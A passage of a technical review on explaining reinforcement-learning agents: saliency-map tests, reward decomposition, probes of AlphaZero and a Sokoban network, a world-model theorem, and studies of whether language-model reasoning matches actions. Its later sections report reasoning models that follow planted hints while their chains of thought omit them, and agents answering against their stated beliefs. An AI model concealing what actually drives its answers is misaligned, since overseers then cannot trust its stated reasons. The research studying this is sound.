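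$$G(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, G(n-k), \qquad G(0) = 1 .$$

Each term picks $k$ variables to have no parents and lets them point at any of the others. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. The formula gives 25 graphs for three variables, 543 for four and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. A computer checking a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years to check all the graphs for ten variables.

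Practical methods don't check every possible graph. In the barley study's random problems, which have 21 variables, allowing each variable at most three parents cuts its possible sets of parents from more than a million to 1,351. An expert can also narrow the search. With four variables, for example, only 168 of the 543 possible graphs remain if the expert says that one particular variable directly affects another. Both shortcuts can rule out the true graph, the first if a variable has more than three parents and the second if the expert is wrong.

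The number of states also grows quickly. Even the simulated factory, with its handful of parts, had 774,144 state-action pairs. This growth matters most for methods that provide guarantees. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer supplies a model of the environment and a logical statement of what the agent must do, and an algorithm constructs a policy that provably satisfies the statement. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that the algorithm needs an explicit, finite model and must search its states exhaustively, which makes the method impractical for the open-ended settings where learning works best.

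All of this assumes that somebody has chosen the variables. Choosing them is easy for a heat pump because the thermometers already exist, but it may be most of the work for a camera image.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, and she objected to DARPA's notional chart of it. She thinks simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and test results. Many different models usually fit such data almost as well as the best one, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps its builders notice errors in the data, and correcting these can improve accuracy more than a complicated model would.

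Rudin was writing mainly about prediction, but she later co-wrote a paper on reinforcement learning with Mansour and Moshkovitz. They proved that mazes with continuous positions always have an optimal policy that is a small tree testing weighted sums. Kohler and colleagues object that a tree policy is not necessarily readable.

The benchmarks support Rudin's claim for small control problems with named variables. In heating, cart-pole and swimmer, a tree loses little or no performance. The Atari results count against a general version of her claim, because the readable policies there depend on something else to find the objects in the images. Trees also lost about half the score on the half-cheetah and the walker, where agents receive named joint angles and speeds, so perception isn't the only difficulty.

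A poor score for one tree doesn't prove that no good tree exists. Most of these experiments test whether a tree can imitate a particular network, called its teacher, and the best small tree may play quite differently from that network. A tree that matches its teacher may also only have matched a weak one, as on lunar lander. So the measured performance gap may be too large on some tasks and too small on others.

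### The safety case for explicit planning

Some researchers would accept lower scores in return for agents whose decisions they can check. SatisfIA, a project by Heitzig and colleagues, starts from the worry that a very capable agent could do great harm by maximising the wrong goal. Its proposed agents have a world model that predicts the consequences of actions and a separate decision algorithm that chooses which action to take. Programmers must write the decision algorithm by hand, so that they know its properties in advance and can ideally prove them. This rules out an agent that consists of one large neural network.

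These agents receive an *aspiration*, a range or target for some result, instead of maximising anything about the state of the world. Before acting, the agent works out which results are still achievable after each possible action and compares them with its aspiration. It then picks some actions that look safe, for example because they change the world little, and chooses among them at random.

In the barley example, treating the crop was worth 82 and leaving it alone was worth 60. An agent that aims for an expected value of exactly 70 can treat with a probability of 10/22, or about 45%, and otherwise do nothing. It can explain precisely why it chose that probability, since it produces the requested expected value. But if the farmer asks why it treated the crop this time, part of the answer is that a random draw came out that way.

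By its own account in 2024, the project was exploratory and had no clear conclusions. Its founders first tried reinforcement learning, but problems with the learning algorithms made it hard to study the decisions. They switched to planning with a world model they assume is good enough, which sets aside the part that is hardest to scale.

One influence on the project was the Open Agency Architecture of David "davidad" Dalrymple. Dalrymple and colleagues have since argued for AI systems with a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification. Such a proof is about the world model, so it protects people only as far as the model matches the world.

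Delgrange proposes that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and keep track of where those models are reliable. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a shortcut is fast and safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier relying on that model would approve the shortcut. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The paper presents this as a research agenda and does not test it.

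## Tests of explanations drawn from trained neural networks

The readable trees in the benchmarks lost about half the score on two simulated running robots. An engineer who cannot accept that loss has to leave the neural network in control and try to explain its choices afterwards. A surrogate tree may disagree with the network in exactly the situations that matter, so other methods examine the network itself to find which parts of the input affect its choice, which rewards it predicts, and what its internal calculations represent. Researchers can test many of the resulting claims by changing something and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

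### Saliency maps and the tunnel in Breakout

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's scores for the actions change, and repeats this across the whole image. Other methods directly compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover whole objects instead of patches.

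People often read saliency maps as showing what the agent is paying attention to. In Breakout, a strong player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can get behind it. A trained agent's map can highlight the area around the tunnel, which makes it look as if the agent is aiming there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. All 46 treated a salient region as the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

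Blurring a patch also creates an image that the game could never produce, so the network's reaction may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself, using Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The game then drew the screen as usual. If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should stay equally salient when the whole wall moves sideways.

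Moving the bricks to the left made the tunnel less salient, and moving them to the right made it more salient. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and the paddle, also changed the saliency pattern. So the saliency map was not evidence that the agent had a general skill of aiming at tunnels. But the test measured saliency, not the paddle's movements, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

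Two further tests used Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover every path on a board while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset this number to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered how much reward the agent earned, usually because the agent died early, so the agent depended on the displayed score somehow. Yet the saliency of the score barely changed. The map correctly identified the score as something that affected the agent, but it did not show what the agent used the score for or which changes would do harm.

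The last test found that enemies did not become more salient as they approached, although they seemed to. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were close to zero.

These experiments show that a convincing saliency map is not enough to establish that an explanation is correct. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those separately. The experiments covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead.

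### Splitting the reward into parts

*Reward decomposition* explains a choice by its expected results. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the reward into types with clear meanings before the agent starts learning. The network then learns a separate action value for each type $c$, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a network learns the barley problem from experience, with one reward for the crop and another for the cost of treatment. If it learns the correct values, it produces the following output.

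| Action | Crop | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 92 | −10 | 82 |
| Don't treat | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An ordinary Q-network would output only 82 and 60. Subtracting one row from the other gives what Qing and colleagues describe as a reward difference explanation:

$$\Delta = (92 - 60,\; -10 - 0) = (32,\; -10).$$

Treating gains 32 on the crop and loses 10 on cost. With a dozen reward types, the list of advantages and disadvantages would be long. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the crop advantage alone is enough, because 32 is more than 10.

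The explanation is faithful in one important respect, since the agent chooses by adding up these same numbers. In longer tasks, each component must be trained to predict the rewards that follow if the agent goes on to take the actions with the highest *total*. If the crop component were trained as if the agent would later act only to benefit the crop, the components would no longer add up to the value of what the agent actually does.

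But this explanation covers only the rewards. The explicit model showed that fungicide cuts the risk of infection from 50% to 10%, and neither probability appears in the table. The agent can also choose well when the components are wrong. If the network overestimated both the value of the treated crop and the cost of treatment by 5, the total would still be 82 and the agent would still treat. Finally, reward decomposition can't be applied to a network already trained on a single reward.

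### Comparing predictions with what happened

Predicted states can supply what predicted rewards leave out. Saulières lists 16 papers whose explanations describe expected states and 10 that describe expected rewards.

Some deep reinforcement learning agents already learn a model that can predict states. Dreamer, for example, trains a neural network to simulate the environment, then trains its policy inside that simulation, a process called "imagination". Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025), in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, use the same simulation to explain the trained agent while it acts. At each step, their method compares predicted states, actions, rewards and values to assess the course the agent took. When the agent fails, this comparison helps show whether the simulation mispredicted events or the agent predicted them correctly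 but misjudged the reward or long-term value.

For a barley-growing agent, this would be the difference between failing to predict the fungus and misestimating the value of an infected crop, and these faults need different fixes. However, a Dreamer policy has learned from past simulations and doesn't simulate its options before each action, so these explanations are still post-hoc.

### Leaving a behaviour out of the training data

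We can also explain an agent through the experience it learned from. If leaving some episodes out of the training data changes the resulting policy, those episodes influenced it. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies this idea to agents with competing objectives. One is a half-cheetah that balances speed against energy use, with weights set by the user.

The method records the trained agent, called the expert, for 25 episodes, cuts the recordings into overlapping 20-step pieces, and groups similar pieces into clusters. A smaller network learns to imitate the expert from all the recordings, and further networks each learn with one cluster left out. The table shows their total rewards when the user gives speed and energy saving equal weight.

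| Training data for the imitator | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without the short hops, the robot ran faster and used more energy, which fits the videos of that cluster. The paper's discussion section mistakenly reports the reverse. Leaving out cluster 2 had the opposite effect, which makes sense because that cluster consisted of fast strides. But cluster 1 also consisted of fast strides, and the robot got faster without it, which is hard to explain. When the user cared mostly about speed, leaving out any one of the six clusters changed neither total by more than 5%.

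The results describe the imitator better than they describe the expert, whose speed total was 1,975, compared with the imitator's 1,781. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that training a new network for every cluster is computationally demanding. Even with a perfect imitator, the method would identify only the habits that shape the balance between speed and energy. It would not tell an operator why the robot took a particular step.

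### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can also look at a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, often with a *linear probe*. To answer a question such as whether a piece is under attack, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The researcher finds the weights from examples where the answer is known. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

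*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

This kind of result shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it, because a network can compute something that has no effect on its moves.

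*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero's activations for directions that might correspond to chess concepts people do not already have. The researchers then checked that another AI agent could learn each concept, and compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to check that the concept was new. Since the concepts had no names, they turned each one into a set of puzzles, which four of the world's top grandmasters studied.

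If a second agent can learn a concept, the concept carries usable information about how to play. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero chose a particular move because of the concept. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search is a more direct record of its choices. To pick a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them, and the researchers gave the grandmasters part of this search as an explanation. The search shows which lines of play AlphaZero explored, but not why the network rated one resulting position above another.

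### Plans inside a Sokoban network

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess and a search algorithm. A *model-free* agent has no built-in model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether such an agent could still learn to plan.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these memories three times before each move.

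The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never." The labels depended on future moves, so the researchers could assign them only after watching the rest of the game.

The probes received only the 32 numbers for a square, yet they did far better than similar probes that received the raw board. This comparison checks whether the probes were computing the answer themselves. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps.

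The routes also improved as the network computed. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the extra rounds of computation. In some examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In others, the agent appeared to replace a short but blocked route with a longer one.

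To find out whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers altered them. For each answer $k$, a trained probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$. Adding these weights to the activations $g$ for a square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. (Each set had 25 designs, which they rotated and mirrored.) The agent normally took the short way. They altered the activations to represent "never" along the short way and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long way.

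| Layer altered | Player's path, probe weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights of a similar size sometimes sent the agent the long way too, so merely disturbing the network can have this effect. Their success varied a lot from one set to another, but the probe weights worked much more often. This is good evidence that the routes represented in the network help determine the agent's moves.

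Bush and colleagues also require a planning agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence that their agent does this is weaker, because it rests mainly on selected examples. They also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether model-free agents can learn to plan in general.

An operator could learn something useful from a decoded route, for example that the player is walking around a box to push it left. Unlike a saliency map, the route shows what the agent is about to bring about. It doesn't show what the agent expected from the alternatives, so it is not yet a full consequence explanation.

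### Foraging agents with predictable futures

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies an agent in a larger and less orderly world. The agent is a simulated animal that lives on a 96-by-96 grid, sees only its surroundings, and must find food and water while avoiding predators. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and after each death the agent starts again in a new arena. Its network has a memory but no built-in world model, and the researchers also trained it to keep track of its own position.

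Watching the agent was enough to learn a good deal about how it foraged. In a new arena, it first looped out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction. Later it mostly moved directly between food patches it had already found. A statistical model of these return visits showed that the agent preferred patches it had visited recently and patches where it had found more food.

The researchers then trained a decoder that predicted the agent's future positions from its internal state with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They regard this as a strong indicator of planning. A simpler possibility is that the agent kept walking in the same direction, so its position 50 steps later could be predicted from its current position, which the network already represented.

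One way to test whether the agent's memory contains a plan would be to alter the decoded destination and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as in Sokoban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe no such intervention. They did train agents without memory, which could not survive for long, but this shows only that the agent needs its memory, not that the memory contains a plan.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

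*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, however engineers build or train them. A world model here is an approximation $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ of the true probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one.

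The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the full state.
- The agent accepts goals. Given a goal and what has happened so far, it picks one definite action.
- A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *composite* goal chains simple goals in order and may offer a choice between several chains. Its *depth* is the length of the longest chain.
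- The agent is competent at every composite goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$. Its chance of success is at least a fixed share of the best possible chance:

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

This last condition is the *regret bound*. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the agent must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If the assumptions hold for some $n$ greater than 1, the agent's choices determine a model whose error satisfies

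$$\big|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The proof gives a procedure for finding the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose we don't know that the office robot's coffee deliveries succeed with probability 0.3. People keep ordering coffee, so we can tell the robot to make ten attempts and let it choose between two goals with its first action. If it turns left, it must succeed at most $k$ times. If it turns right, it must succeed more than $k$ times. The robot cannot influence whether an attempt succeeds, so it should choose the goal that is more likely to be met.

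The chance of at most two successes is 38%, so with $k = 2$ a perfect agent turns right. The chance of at most three is 65%, so with $k = 3$ it turns left. Since the switch happens at 3 out of 10, we estimate 0.3. We only had to see the robot's first action each time.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because the robot would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. An imperfect agent makes the estimate worse. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4. More attempts narrow the range, but they also make the goal deeper, since $N$ attempts require competence at depth $2N + 1$. The table shows the bound on the error for the robot's true probability of 0.3.

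| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Halving the model's error requires goals about four times as deep. But even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the highest possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it does so on deep enough goals.

The bound is less reassuring for rare events. If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening, the estimate at depth 201 with $\delta = 0.1$ could be off by 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the actual chance. So an agent can meet the regret bound even if its policy contains little information about rare accidents.

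Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate goals, even perfect choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The agent only has to pick the best action, which can stay the same while the probabilities change, as with the office robot's tree policy. The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban agent either, because it does not accept different goals.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. But these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to.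 The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but doesn't test whether a model-free network contains a model.

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 only reduced the error of the most experienced agents from 0.034 to 0.031. This is probably because the agents answered according to their own models, which contained mistakes that more questioning could not remove.

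A faithful explanation needs the agent's own model, including its mistakes. The theorem is about the true probabilities, because it assumes the agent succeeds in the real world. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model.

The procedure would be laborious for large problems. The richer office robot has 160,000 transition probabilities for each action, and each needs its own series of questions. The result would also lack some causal information because, as Richens and colleagues note, transition probabilities are generally not enough to tell which of two variables affects the other when both change in the same step. The barley agent made this kind of mistake about nitrogen and protein, and a recovered table of probabilities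 might not reveal it.

### Containing a model, reading it and acting on it

Even if a network contains a model, we may not be able to read it, or it may not have influenced the action we want to explain.

The theorem supports the claim that a general agent contains a model, but only in the sense that its choices across many goals determine the probabilities. A table listing a good action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Successful probes show that particular networks contain information about chess concepts or future moves, which is much less than a model of how the environment responds to every action.

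Interpreting a trained network requires knowing what to look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance that directions of movement on each square would matter. The comparison with the raw board then confirmed that the network, and not just the probe, contained this information. Researchers studying AlphaZero found concepts that had no names and had to convey them through puzzles. The either-or procedure requires no guess about the network's activations, but someone has to supply the list of states and an agent that understands the goals.

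Showing that a model produced a particular action requires an intervention, unless the agent is designed to choose from the displayed values, as in reward decomposition. Among these studies of plans and concepts, only the Sokoban experiment altered a decoded plan and produced the expected change in behaviour. Its results are success rates over specially designed levels, so explaining one move in an ordinary game would require repeating the intervention in that position.

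The barley problem suggests a stricter test. Suppose a trained network chooses to treat the crop, and a probe decodes from its activations a 50% risk of infection without treatment. If the choice depends on comparing that risk with the cost of fungicide, the network should keep treating as we edit its activations to lower the decoded risk, until the risk reaches about 16%. We would not expect a network that had only learned to treat in hot seasons to switch at that point. None of these studies has tested whether a network switches at a predicted threshold.

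## Language-model agents: whether the stated reason matches the action

Researchers had to guess what the Sokoban network might represent and train probes to look for it before they could read the network's plans. A language-model agent seems much easier to interpret because it writes its reasons in ordinary English.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out what it writes, for example by running a web search or moving a robot's arm. Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning, often rewarding each answer that passes an automatic check. Through this training, *reasoning models* learn to write out their working, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Their policies are as hard to interpret as those of any other large network, but they can produce text that states beliefs and gives reasons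 for preferring one action to another.

A chain of thought differs from a post-hoc explanation because the model writes it before answering and takes it as input for the answer, so the text can influence the action. But the model still has the original question as input and can answer from that without relying on its written reasons. A reward for correct answers does not penalise this.

Suppose a farmer asks a language-model agent whether to treat the barley, and mentions that the season is hot and that a fungicide salesman recommends treatment. The agent writes that hot weather favours fungus and advises treating. The reason is sensible, but the agent might have advised against treatment if the farmer had not mentioned the salesman. The farmer can find out by asking the same question without mentioning him.

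### Planting a hint

Chen and colleagues built an experiment on this idea in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher treats the hint as the cause. Another language model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

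Young used 498 questions, from general academic subjects to graduate-level science. Hints in the text led to 10,276 switches. The table compares the judge's results with those of a second check, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword-based check |
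|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

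The results of the two checks differ most for the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention that opinion and still present the answer as the result of independent work, so a keyword search overestimates how often models give the real reason.

Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% on the judge's count, and their size explained very little of the difference. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the new experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. Young offers three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed. These rates depend on the test as well as the model, so 75% is not a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

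Some of the switches may also be accidents, because small changes to a question can change a model's answer. When Young changed nothing except the order of the options, putting the target first, the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 cases with the hint about an earlier conversation were also accidental, the acknowledgment rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, because a model that switched by accident has no hint to acknowledge.

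All of these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a person reading the reasoning behind a good decision would rarely learn that it came from advice.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. According to Young, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so training did not reward more accurate explanations.

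People who see only the final reply learn even less. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B alone, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their replies. A simpler explanation is that they kept their replies short because the prompt told them to select one answer.

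### Is an incomplete reason unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network. They argue that much of what hint experiments measure is incompleteness, and that an incomplete text may still describe part of the real process.

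The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots. If the model now gave a different answer, the original text must have contributed to the answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

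They also sampled many replies to each question. If $c$ of the $n$ replies that follow the hint also mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

With the professor hint and 16 tries, the chance that at least one reply mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase with more tries as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only one reply in eight would reach 88% after 16 tries. An operator normally gets one chain of thought per action, so the one-in-eight rate is the relevant number for the operator.

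Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and write $x_h$ and $c_h$ for the versions with the hint. Averaged over questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

To measure the indirect effect in the barley example, we would take the reasoning the agent wrote after hearing about the salesman and paste it below a question that doesn't mention him. If this makes the agent more likely to recommend treatment, some of the salesman's influence came through the reasoning. That could happen even if the agent never named him, perhaps because it wrote mostly about the hot weather and left out the cost of fungicide.

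With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though none of these chains of thought mentioned the hint. When a data tag contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was often wrong, but their other results held when they kept only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words.

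A chain of thought can help produce an answer and still leave out what changed it. If a salesman's call influenced an agent's advice to a farmer, but the agent's stated reason mentions only the hot weather, the farmer would expect the same advice the next time it is hot, whether or not a salesman has called. That prediction could be wrong whether we call the stated reason unfaithful or incomplete.

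### Comparing stated beliefs with the evidence

Hint experiments test whether a stated reason leaves something out. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an agent's stated belief fits the evidence and whether the agent acts on that belief.

In one task, an agent has to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It sees images of the table, and at each turn it can lift a cup or give its final answer. Suppose it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. Before its next action, the agent writes a *belief line* that lists the answers it considers possible. The correct line would be "Possible: cups 2, 4".

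The simulator can work out exactly what the agent should believe. In these tasks, each observation simply rules some possibilities out. If $C$ is the set of possibilities that fit everything the agent has seen, and $p_0(h)$ is the probability of possibility $h$ at the start, the *exact posterior* is

$$\Pr(h \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{p_0(h)}{\sum_{k \in C} p_0(k)} \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } C,$$

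and zero for everything else. The four cups start at one quarter each, and after two lifts cups 2 and 4 have a probability of one half each. The agent should therefore lift another cup, because that will reveal where the cylinder is, whereas a guess now would be wrong half the time.

Sin and colleagues tested three models that accept both images and text. HiddenGames includes the cups task, other tabletop puzzles and a version of Minesweeper. In Pro-Worlds, the agent views a large picture through a small window and has up to 35 moves to find the information it needs. In RoboQuest, a robot searches simulated kitchens, for example weighing several parcels to find the odd one out. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so the researchers checked whether the agent had gathered each piece of evidence the task required.

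The models' actions often didn't match their own belief lines. When the evidence was insufficient and the line named several possible answers, the models still gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the benchmark. Prompting them to reconsider helped little on most tasks. In the tabletop puzzles, they went back to gather more evidence in only 2% to 17% of the cases where a program prompted them to check their first answer.

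### Training agents to act on what they state

Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage guessing, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer backed by evidence. Sin and colleagues instead base the reward on a comparison between each action and the choices of a "teacher", a planning program that looks ahead using the exact posterior. When cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, lifting one of them scores 0 and naming either scores −7.42, even if the guess is right.

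During training, the agent writes several alternative turns from the same position, and the update makes the higher-scoring turns more likely. Each turn includes the belief line, but the reward depends only on whether the action suits the evidence.

After this training, the agents gave a final answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line named several possibilities. The next table shows the share of all final answers that came with a line naming several possibilities, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. The ranges cover the three models.

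| Tasks | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop puzzles | 23–59% | 6–30% |
| Other HiddenGames tasks | 22–40% | 1–29% |
| Pro-Worlds | 57–91% | 0.3–3.3% |
| RoboQuest | 27–46% | 20–24% |

The agents became much more consistent, but in RoboQuest at least one answer in five still contradicted the belief line. (In Pro-Worlds, the trained agents also gave many answers with an open line after running out of moves, when they had no other choice. The figures after training leave these out.)

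Average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points after training. The agents gained by waiting for more evidence, since with equally strong evidence their answers were no more accurate than before. Their belief lines did not become consistently more accurate either. In Pro-Worlds, the line matched the exact posterior on 76% to 82% of turns before training and 69% to 75% after.

An agent can therefore act on a wrong belief. In the tabletop puzzles, when trained agents had seen enough to identify the answer and listed just one in their final belief line, that answer was correct only 70% of the time. The teacher, which gets the exact posterior from the simulator and doesn't have to interpret images, solved 97.5% of HiddenGames and all of Pro-Worlds. The best trained agent scored 48.5% on HiddenGames and 32.4% on Pro-Worlds.

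Rewarding accurate belief lines did not work as a substitute, because learning to state a belief well did not teach the agent to use it. One model rewarded only for its belief line scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, almost the same as before training, and did worse on the other two benchmarks.

Even when a line matches an action, the line may not have produced it, because both may follow from the reasoning the agent wrote just before. A stricter test would change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" and see whether the agent stops searching, much as the Sokoban researchers altered a decoded route. The line may also leave something out. When its line named a single answer, one trained model gave a final answer on 66% of turns if the evidence supported only one answer, but on 32% if the evidence still allowed several. This gap may only reflect differences between the games, because the two rates were almost identical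 for the tabletop puzzles, at about 79% each across the three models.

Computing the posterior requires a task with known rules. The belief line also doesn't show when one answer is more likely than another. For the barley farmer, "Possible: healthy, infected" is true whether the risk of infection is 5% or 50%, but treatment is worth its cost only when the risk is above about 16%.

### Will the reasoning stay readable?

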